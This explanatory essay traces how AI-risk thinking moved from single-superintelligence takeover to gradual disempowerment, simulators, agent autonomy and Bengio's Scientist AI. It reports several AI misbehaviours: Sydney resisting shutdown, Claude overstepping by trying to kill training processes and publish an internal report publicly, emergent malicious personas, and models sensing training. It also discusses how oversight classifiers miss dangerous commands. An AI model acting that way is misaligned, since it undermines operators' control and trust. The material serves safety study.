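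Adamczewski found that writers had generally made the newer arguments in much less detail, often in a few blog posts. They had not explained, for example, why people could not fix misaligned systems while those systems were still weak. Rohin Shah replied that a weak system might be hard to fix and still useful enough to keep, which is plausible but not a worked-out case. So more thorough argument does not explain why the new stories spread. They did have one logical advantage, since they could come true without a sudden jump.

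The best measure of how far opinion had moved is a 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the five: a single superintelligence, each of Christiano's two stories, a war caused by AI, and deliberate misuse.

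No scenario was a clear favorite. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". On average, respondents gave 18% to Christiano's story about measurement and 16% each to his story about influence-seeking and to the single superintelligence. But respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence since entering the field.

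That last figure helps answer one of Adamczewski's readers, who suggested that people worried about misuse or war already existed in 2010 and had perhaps simply joined the community since. Newcomers may explain part of the spread of opinion, but not why so many people changed their own estimates. Those people may have found a sudden jump just as plausible as before, but decided that something else would probably go wrong first.

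The survey has serious limits. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios overlap, since influence-seeking machines could also start a war. The definition of an AI catastrophe was so broad that it technically covered a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett said they would do many things differently another time.

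Later evidence is less direct. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews with people in the field, reports that takeover by unaligned AI was still the most common story, though some interviewees emphasised inequality, collapsing institutions or the gradual disempowerment of humanity. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk answered a survey about where resources should go. They leaned very slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, and 73% wanted more spent on the danger that people would use AI to seize power. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook and had given them memos promoting that topic. The survey did not cover which catastrophe was most likely, so it cannot show whether the even split of 2021 has lasted.

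### Why institutions serve people

The fullest account of gradual failure is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025). It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. This need is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need disappears, and competition will push aside those who still rely on people.

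Taxing people's income and spending gives a government a financial reason to look after them, and AI could weaken that reason. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If it neglects the schools and people's output falls by a tenth, it loses $8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. If AI companies came to pay $395 billion and people only $5 billion, the same neglect would cost the government $0.5 billion, or 0.125% of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

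The next change is in the use of force. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated weapons do neither, and automated surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it starts. The law changes after that. Politicians ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and eventually what the existing law means, until citizens need an AI of their own to deal with the state at all. Elections may continue throughout. Crime may fall and public services may improve, so people could be comfortable and still have no way to change anything. In the worst case, the state comes to treat them as a nuisance or a threat.

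Other institutions could step in, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may only move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but then people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI will also use their money to influence politics and culture.

None of this requires an AI to plot against anyone. In Christiano's story about measurement, the machines pursue slightly wrong goals, but Kulveit and colleagues say that each system could do what its operators ask while civilisation as a whole drifts away from what people want. They conclude that aligning individual systems will not be enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the drift.

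### Would aligned AI be enough?

That conclusion drew the most serious objection. One critic on LessWrong decided that the convincing versions of the paper's argument depended either on misaligned AI or on a few people taking power from the rest. The critic argued that if AI systems served their owners, people could have them invest their savings, warn them of trouble and represent them in politics. Heads of state and company bosses would also have good reason to notice that they were losing control, and the means to stop it. In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another commenter argued that gradual disempowerment was the kind of problem that corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI, roughly, helps people understand and correct what it is doing.

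The paper's co-authors replied that most AI systems will serve institutions, which are distinct from the people nominally in charge of them. A government's AI that was loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, so other people would resist it. An AI loyal to the state as a whole might leave every official, including the president, approving decisions they had not made. Savings would not fully protect people either, because property rights depend on the state. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in a world without wages they would have nothing.

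These replies show how people could lose power without any AI disobeying. They explain less well why nobody would reverse the process. The critic could not see why people with honest and capable AI advisers would fail to bring it under control. One co-author answered that leaders already ignore good advice, and that many would accept wealth and power for the next hundred years even if their AI did as it pleased afterwards. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend on a great many people making the same bad bargain.

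The two sides also argued about kings. In the thirteenth century the English king had a real say over customs revenue, but today's king has almost none, even though His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects it in his name. The co-authors took this as an example of a ruler gradually losing power while keeping the title. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I had been executed and James II deposed, and that later kings gave up power peacefully because they remembered this. On that reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent takeover followed by some prudent concessions.

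Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects on sociological grounds that in gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that the expectation of advanced AI could set off major conflicts before the technology arrives. A reviewer had similarly complained that Critch's stories assume firms always make the most efficient change, although large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel.

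Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and gave reasons why this might not succeed. Jedlička is right, though, that they say far more about how resistance could fail than about how it could work. His argument is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it does not show that people would win the resulting conflicts, particularly if governments had already automated their police.

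### From paper to research topic

The idea moved quickly into academic work. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of the paper, appeared in 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. That August, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) used the scenario as one of its pathways to disaster, in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to live. It concluded that much of the work of managing this risk would have to come after AI systems were built, in how society adopts them and supports those who lose out. By August 2026, Jedlička had described gradual scenarios as a new class of account with several papers in it and criticized them at length, which suggests that the idea had gained supporters.

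The idea also has a team behind it. Kulveit belongs to Charles University's Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which announced itself in 2022. His co-authors came from several other institutions and included David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch. Researchers have begun to build practical tools. They have started an index to track how much influence people are losing, and are training language models only on text from before a given date to test how well the models can forecast social change. One of those involved describes the research as still in "beta".

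The influence of funding is harder to trace. The Long-Term Future Fund linked to *What failure looks like* in its August 2019 grant recommendations, and Open Philanthropy did so in its February 2025 list of technical safety research it wanted to fund. These links show that grantmakers knew Christiano's stories, but not that anyone received a grant to study gradual failure.

### How much of the old picture survived?

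Christiano's second story is still about agents with the wrong goals that deceive people until they can take over. He removed the single machine and made the sudden jump optional. He wrote that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Readers who already thought of AI risk in terms of such agents had to change their views very little to accept this story, and less than they would to accept the later ones.

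| Story | Systems | Do the AIs need wrong goals? | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | One | Yes | One system suddenly outruns the rest |
| Christiano on measurement | Many | Yes, slightly wrong ones | AI optimises what people can measure |
| Christiano on influence-seeking | Many | Yes | Systems stop cooperating after a shock |
| Critch's Production Web | Many | Disputed | Companies compete by removing people |
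| Gradual disempowerment | Many | No, according to its authors | Institutions stop needing people |

If familiarity helps an idea spread, stories that kept more of the old picture should have been received more easily. The LessWrong scores fit this, with 437 points for Christiano's post and 271 for Critch's in the copies that record them. But length is a simpler explanation that fits the scores equally well. Christiano's post takes about 10 minutes to read and Critch's takes 22, while Critch's November 2020 post, which surveys research areas, takes 50 and has 204 points. Christiano was also one of the best-known researchers in the field, which may have helped his post.

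Two reviews of Critch's 2021 post distinguish between these explanations better than the scores do. One reviewer considered it among the most important posts ever written on AI catastrophe and assigned it to everyone he mentored. He thought Drexler had already seen that the danger need not come from one agent taking over, which was the central insight, but that Drexler's report was "completely unreadable and so no one cared". The other reviewer agreed that Critch's post was well written but called it a distraction, arguing that the biggest problems did involve agency. Good writing got both reviewers to take the idea seriously, but they disagreed about whether to stop framing the risk in terms of agents.

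Christiano's stories also had the advantage of describing machine learning as people practised it in 2019. Readers could see systems exploiting badly chosen measures without having to imagine a machine that rewrote itself. But this advantage can't have been decisive, because Drexler also drew heavily on current machine learning and almost no one else developed his model.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the hardest case for all of these explanations. It is long, says little about how developers train AI, and denies that alignment would be enough. But it was well timed, because by 2025 AI was taking over enough paid work for readers to picture how disempowerment might begin. It was also easier for safety researchers to accept than Drexler's report, which had made their work on agents sound unnecessary. Kulveit and his co-authors told them that this work was necessary but would leave a second problem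 unsolved.

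## What did language models and AI agents show about the tool-or-agent dispute?

Karnofsky had imagined general AI as a planner that scores possible actions and displays the best one, while Gwern had expected it to come from systems that learn by acting. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, fit neither description. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, yet it could write stories, answer questions and produce computer code. Given only the first two moves by each side in a chess game, it continued with mostly good moves for some time before its output stopped making sense as chess.

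### One predictor, many characters

In September 2022 a writer using the name janus published "Simulators", the LessWrong essay that later outscored Demski's parable. Janus concluded that GPT matched none of Bostrom's castes. An oracle aims to give correct answers, whereas GPT continues a text in the most likely way, even when that means including mistakes. A tool has a task, but GPT's training gave it none beyond prediction. An agent has goals of its own, but GPT can write plans for characters with conflicting goals, such as a smuggler and the customs officer trying to catch him.

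Janus therefore separated the simulator, meaning the trained model, from the characters that appear in its output. The laws of physics determine how a person moves without wanting what the person wants, and janus thought a model was related to its characters in much the same way. One way to write this down is:

P(next word) = sum over characters of P(character, given the text so far) × P(next word, given that character)

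Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The model assigns an 80% chance that the text comes from a geography textbook, where "Canberra" would follow 99% of the time, and a 20% chance that it comes from a comedy sketch, where "Canberra" would follow 10% of the time. It therefore gives "Canberra" a probability of about 81%. A prompt that reads more like a sketch will lower that figure, even though the model still contains the same information about geography. The formula describes only the output, and the network need not run through a list of characters to produce it.

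A model trained this way lacks some of the incentives that had worried people about oracles. Its trainers score it against text that already exists, so it can't improve its score by making the world more predictable. Finnveden had identified this condition in the 2019 argument over the Predict-O-Matic. But the characters can have any goals, and if someone connects the model to a program that carries out a character's plans, those goals can affect the world.

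The idea spread quickly. LessWrong's moderators featured the essay, and four months later Alexander (2023) explained the idea to the readers of Astral Codex Ten in *Janus' simulators*. Some people who used GPT a lot said the essay had put into words something they already half knew. Others complained that it only stated the obvious, and janus partly agreed.

One reviewer thought the core thesis was wrong, citing Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the number has to factorise it. "Imitator" is therefore a misleading word for a system whose training rewards abilities that no human author had. Janus had also said that a predictor could surpass the people it learned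 from, but the main example was poor. A system called Decision Transformer had supposedly reached top performance after learning from random behaviour. A researcher who had tested this reported that, with random data, it managed only 4% of what it achieved with expert data.

A more practical objection was that companies did not sell pure predictors. They adjusted their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward, and "Simulators" said little about what this did. Janus replied that in theory it could amount to choosing among characters, if training also penalised the model for straying from its original predictions. The best policy is then:

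new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a rude answer nine times as often as a polite one, and the reward doubles the odds of politeness when β is 1. The ratio of rude to polite answers falls from 9:1 to 4.5:1, as it would after one modest piece of evidence about who is speaking. But Anthropic had used a β of about 0.001, which is equivalent to doubling the odds a thousand times and leaves virtually no rude answers. Actual training stops well before that point, so the formula could not be used to determine how much of the original predictor survived.

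### Could people use a pure predictor safely?

If prediction was the safe part, people might try to get useful work from a predictor without turning it into anything else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examined this proposal at length. It returned to the oracle research of Armstrong's 2019 contest, which Hubinger had entered, but researchers now had a working predictor they could question.

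Hubinger and his co-authors compared a model's training data to the view from a camera. A user supplies some observations, such as a researcher starting a project, and asks what the camera would show a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher would do during that year. They considered this approach the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they expected it to be easier to train a model to pursue than almost any other.

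Users can specify only what the camera shows, which may differ from what is true. For example, it may show a diamond in a vault because a thief has put a picture of one in front of the lens. The model will also infer causes from what it observes. With little information about Hubinger, it may infer from his leaving the San Francisco Bay Area that he is going home to his family. If its information includes that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may judge an earthquake more likely.

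The most dangerous conclusion concerns who wrote the text. Suppose a user asks for a brilliant future paper on AI safety. The model expects AI systems to write 1% of future papers, and expects one in 50 of those to be this good, compared with one in 10,000 of the papers people write. Then:

P(an AI wrote it) = (0.01 × 0.02) ÷ (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

So the model would probably be predicting the work of another AI, and if it predicted a malign one, its output would be what that AI would write. cousin_it had run into almost the same problem in 2019 with messages from the future. The problem gets worse as users ask for better work, because fewer people could have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues called such problems potentially fatal, though they hoped that careful prompts could keep the model predicting humans.

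Their proposal helped researchers think about language models, but companies did not build their products around it. The basic reason, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that developers never wanted a predictor for its own sake. They train one because predicting text well teaches a model facts and reasoning, and then they turn it into an assistant.

### Scoring the 2012 forecasts

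In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right in the tool-or-agent dispute (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, 2023). People on Twitter had been saying that nobody should trust Yudkowsky because of his past predictions. West also wanted to know whether safety strategies relying on tool-like AI were promising.

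JP Addison thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". Single systems could do far more than the tool camp had expected, but they were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he would have expected so much general ability to require agency. When he reread Karnofsky's post, he found its claim fairly narrow: AI did not have to be an agent. The AI of 2023 seemed to support that claim, though Addison still expected agents to arrive eventually.

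Others disagreed about whether language models showed agency. Habryka pointed to Sydney, a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted, which had tried to talk people out of shutting it down. Addison answered that testers had to coax GPT-4 into showing even rudimentary agency. RobertM thought the distinction between tools and agents was basically irrelevant to safety, because a plan good enough to steer the world is dangerous whoever carries it out.

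Another reader brought up an old illustration of the agent picture, in which an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room to be as sure as possible that the cauldron is full. The reader doubted that a robot running on a language model would do this, since ChatGPT already interpreted most instructions with plenty of common sense. This also weakens Yudkowsky's old worry about a tool that would overwrite everyone's music without mentioning it. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people feel about their music. That doesn't guarantee that its output will reflect those feelings, but it makes an accidental omission less likely.

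Only Daniel Kokotajlo offered a test with a date in West's thread. He thought AI was clearly heading towards the agents that MIRI had worried about. He would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people and could not learn as they went, and coordination was not the reason. He would be wrong by this test only if all of these conditions held, and leading systems could take long series of actions without people well before 2028.

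Much of the disagreement arose because Karnofsky made two forecasts. He said that a general tool was possible and that people should expect one by default. GPT-4 was good evidence for the first forecast but could not settle the second, which depended on what developers would do with such a model.

### From answers to actions

From about 2024, developers put much more computing power into reinforcement learning on practical tasks, such as fixing a program. They also let models run code, edit files and use the web.

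METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates how long a task can take people before a model's chance of completing it drops to 50%, and calls that length the model's time horizon. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

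These figures measure how hard a task is, not how long the model takes, and models often finish several times faster than a person would. The figures also vary widely by field. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing a screen and operating a computer, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works alone. Half of its turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from just under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thought that part of it came from users growing more trusting or more ambitious. It concluded that models could handle more independence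 than people gave them.

Agents have also spread fast, at least among programmers. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Programming still accounted for almost half of the actions in Anthropic's autonomy study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### Who still approves each step?

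At the start of 2026, people were still involved in most of agents' actions. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions taken through its programming interface had a human in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The share with a human in the loop was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), probably because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds.

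As people gained experience with Claude Code, they moved from checking each action in advance to watching for trouble. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

In August Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users for step-by-step approval by default. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its apps.

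Anthropic tested the change on 1,053 paid programmers by slipping one clearly dangerous command into each session. The programmers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier missed only six of the commands that the programmers refused, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943. The programmers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

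Anthropic has a stake in this result, and the programmers were working in a test environment. They might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But the 97% approval rate comes from real users, and the software developer Simon Willison, who had no product to defend, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. He also pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

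These results complicate Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, while working for Anthropic staff, tried to shut down processes on about two thousand machines, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. A tool would have displayed those commands and let a person decide whether to run them. That helps only if the person reads them, and most people stop reading after dozens of requests in an afternoon.

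Users do read plans. When Claude presents a whole plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. A plan comes up for review only once, and users are better placed than Claude to judge whether it matches what they want. This is close to Karnofsky's original Google Maps example, in which the software suggests a route and the user decides whether to take it.

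Human approval has also lasted where mistakes could be serious. Anthropic still tells people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems on the strength of automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026) in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*. So large a drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it does not suggest that firms are rushing to remove human approval. Consumers are even more cautious, with only one in ten trusting an agent to complete a purchase without their approval, according to Hale (2026) in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*.

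Surveys of organisations give a mixed picture, partly because they ask different questions.

- Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reported that agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone. Accuracy and security worried 82% of respondents.
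- More than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, as Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported in November.
- The accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. In EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 41% said that agents could make or approve material decisions, while 6% could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents.

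The last pair of figures is the most worrying. Many organisations seem to have handed over decisions before they could catch the mistakes.

### Which of Gwern's predictions came true?

Gwern predicted that economic pressure would turn tools into agents, and that agents would also be more intelligent. The first prediction has held up very well. Developers turned their predictors into agents within a few years, and users turned off approval prompts before the companies did. Anthropic says that teams using the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. That may be because keener programmers adopted it first, but managers who see the figure still have a reason to try it. The exceptions, where people still review a plan or a purchase, also fit Gwern's reasoning about delay, since one such review takes little time compared with reviewing every command.

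The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. GPT-3 and GPT-4 acquired most of their knowledge from a fixed body of text, without choosing what to read or trying anything out, which is not what one would expect from Gwern's argument. Reinforcement learning then made such models much better at long tasks. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and links the difference to the growth of reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with that explanation, although the underlying models were improving too.

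Researchers still disagree about how much of this ability is new. One view is that reinforcement learning mainly draws out skills that a model has already learned from text. Marks and colleagues cite one study that supports this view, in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original data, and one that does not, in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. A critic of Gwern's essay had compared the predictor to a forklift that does the heavy lifting while a lighter agent steers. The comparison still describes the order of events fairly well, because developers built agents out of predictors, although those agents now outperform plain predictors on long tasks.

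Karnofsky's argument for tools stayed the same through all of this, while the apparent verdict on his forecast changed twice.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent example | AlphaGo | ChatGPT | Programming agents |
| Main source of ability | Practice with rewards | Predicting text | Predicting text, then practice with rewards |
| Who acts on the output | The program, within a game | The user | Often the program |
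| "General AI will be a tool by default" | Looks wrong | Looks plausible | Looks wrong |

Judging the forecast by the best system of the day would have misled people in 2022. In 2016 it would have led them to the right answer, but on weak evidence, because AlphaGo could only play Go. The people who did best in West's thread considered what developers had an incentive to build after GPT-4, and that incentive had been part of the argument since 2012.

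### What is left of the simulator?

The simulator framing outlasted the pure predictors it first described because researchers adapted it to explain the assistants that replaced them. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, credit janus and Hubinger, among others, for the idea. They propose that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what sort of character would behave as the training examples show.

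This accounts for some odd experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code for people who had not asked for it, the models' output also began to include wishes to harm humans or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made a malicious character more probable. The same examples did not have this effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Another team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

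So goals still mattered in systems built on prediction, though an optimist in 2022 might have hoped otherwise. An assistant can pursue goals because the character it plays has them, and it can pick up bad ones from fiction. When Claude Opus 4 was given an opening in which it was supposedly hiding a secret goal, it completed the thought with "making paperclips". Its developers had not trained it to pursue that goal, but its training text contained plenty of stories about AIs that did.

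It remains uncertain whether the Assistant character accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the model is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant for as long as that is useful. To test this, Anthropic's researchers wrote a passage in which a person flips a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a task it likes or one it strongly dislikes, and had the model continue the person's words. In one version, it chose the result that led to the task it liked 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the model typically favored the two results about equally. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking, which should not happen if the model is a perfectly neutral engine.

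More reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. Programs that start from scratch can become superhuman at chess by playing themselves, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it. Marks and colleagues did not find the account any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They think it might fail for systems that do work unlike anything a person does, such as directly running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

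## Why do some researchers still argue for non-agent AI?

By 2025 the leading AI companies were building agents and customers were buying them. This went against Karnofsky's forecast but didn't settle whether tools are safer, as he had claimed. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues took up that claim, proposing that people could and should build general AI without agency. Bengio thinks agents are so dangerous that the world needs an alternative. His position is easy to confuse with that of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, who think the danger is exaggerated. They hold that AI, including agents, is an ordinary technology that people can keep under control.

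### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio helped invent deep learning and was one of the doubters when *Superintelligence* came out. Ten years later, he co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which argued that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world, and that taking away any one of these would remove most of the risk of losing control. The paper proposed keeping the intelligence, eliminating the goals and, as a precaution, limiting the affordances to reporting probabilities.

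Their design, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data, given the theory)

Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight, so a longer theory has to earn its place by fitting the data better. Once the weights add up to 1, the answer to a question is an average:

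P(answer) = sum over theories of weight × P(answer, given the theory)

Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant, and two theories fit the plant's records equally well. Under one, the change has a 1% risk of causing a leak. Under the other, which is one bit longer, the risk is 60%. The shorter theory gets two-thirds of the weight and the longer one gets a third, so the average risk is about 21%. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the shorter theory and report 1%, since ordinary training does not penalise it for ignoring the other. If the owners block anything riskier than 5%, they would block the change based on the average but allow it based on the network's estimate.

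Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both the world model and the inference machine. Bengio and his co-authors expect more computing power to bring the inference machine closer to the one correct answer, because it can train on examples the world model generates. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

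The training data also need preparation, because people write for their own purposes, including to deceive, and a language model that learns to continue their text may pick up those purposes. Scientist AI would therefore store measurements and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of who wrote what. If a thousand web pages praised a vitamin pill, possible explanations would include that the pill works and that the manufacturer paid for the pages. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

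The other main requirement is "consequence-invariance", which means the effects of a prediction must never influence training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, explains the reason with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game and gains from being right. Scientist AI would gain nothing by making its predictions come true, because its trainers would score it only on how well it explained a fixed set of data.

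### Does it answer the old objections?

Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that their design resembles the oracles that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the main difference as the stage at which safety is introduced. Earlier researchers mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio's group wants to train one that never develops preferences.

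They handle self-fulfilling forecasts in two steps. As with Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Before releasing it, the system also predicts how much harm the release would cause, and withholds the answer if:

log(odds of harm if released ÷ odds of harm if withheld) > α

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and α is a threshold that the designers choose. The bank has a 0.1 chance of failing if nobody makes a forecast. Publishing the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.5 would multiply the odds of failure by nine, while publishing 0.1 would slightly less than double them. A threshold set at a doubling of the odds would block the first forecast and allow the second.

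This works well for the bank, but the formula measures relative changes. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies the odds by ten. An answer that raises it from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5, although it does far more damage on average. Designers would have to account for this when setting thresholds, and they would also have to list the harms, so the guardrail brings back some of the problem of human values. In response, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system consider many interpretations of a safety rule and block an action that plausibly violates any of them. This is cautious, but a vague enough rule would block a lot of useful work.

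Yudkowsky objected that an oracle needs goals to think, since it must choose what to investigate. In the 2026 version of Bengio and colleagues' design, a component called the Explainer proposes lines of reasoning and the Predictor judges how probable each step is. They concede part of Yudkowsky's point by accepting that creative work can need some agency, but they put that agency in separate code that people can audit.

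They also answer Gwern's argument that systems learn faster when they choose their own data. Scientist AI can work out which experiment would be most informative without aiming for any particular result. Suppose two theories are equally likely. A test that succeeds 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other would yield about 0.53 bits of information on average, more than half of the one bit needed to settle the question, while a test that succeeds half the time under both would yield none. People can then run the chosen test, but waiting for them would be a severe handicap in programming, where an agent can run hundreds of tests in an hour.

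Critics also complained that nobody could understand tools' plans. Because the theories in Scientist AI are statements about causes and effects, a user could ask it to justify any step, and then to justify that answer. But Bengio and colleagues expect many of the inference machine's quick answers to remain opaque. They compare the machine to a physicist who can judge how water will flow but can't put the judgment into words.

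### Could an agent develop inside the predictor?

The 2025 paper gives several reasons to think the system would not develop a hidden agenda. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. It has one correct answer to aim for, which leaves it no freedom to pick an answer that would better serve a plan. A theory that included a hidden agenda would also need more instructions, and ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024. Finally, plotting would use computing power that the system needs for making predictions.

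The argument that an agenda would make a theory longer assumes there is an honest theory to add the agenda to. In 2019, Hubinger used the same preference for simplicity to argue the opposite, that a predictor might come to model itself. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

In 2026 they added a theorem showing that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many separate answers in a coordinated way, which nothing in its training rewards. As a simplified example, suppose a plan needs 20 such underestimates and each has a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident. The chance of all 20 is one in 10^20 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if they all come from one shared blind spot.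 How reassuring the proof is therefore depends on its assumptions about how such errors cluster, which nobody can check by theory alone.

Bengio and colleagues state other limits themselves. The theorem measures safety by what the data imply, so a hazard that is missing from the data could go unnoticed. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Much of the safety argument also depends on a process for sorting facts from claims, and they list what that process must achieve but do not supply a finished method.

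Consequence-invariance would also be hard for a business to follow, because developers could not let the results of using one version influence their choice of the next. A company that releases two versions and keeps the one its customers prefer breaks this rule, even if its training code contains no reference to customers.

By late 2026 LawZero's main results were theoretical. It had proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions, and its research page describes work on existing language models. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the tested kinds of disturbance in training, so a model might learn to detect when it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about ordinary models,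 but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would work better.

### What if people want an agent?

Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, much as Tallinn had described to Karnofsky.

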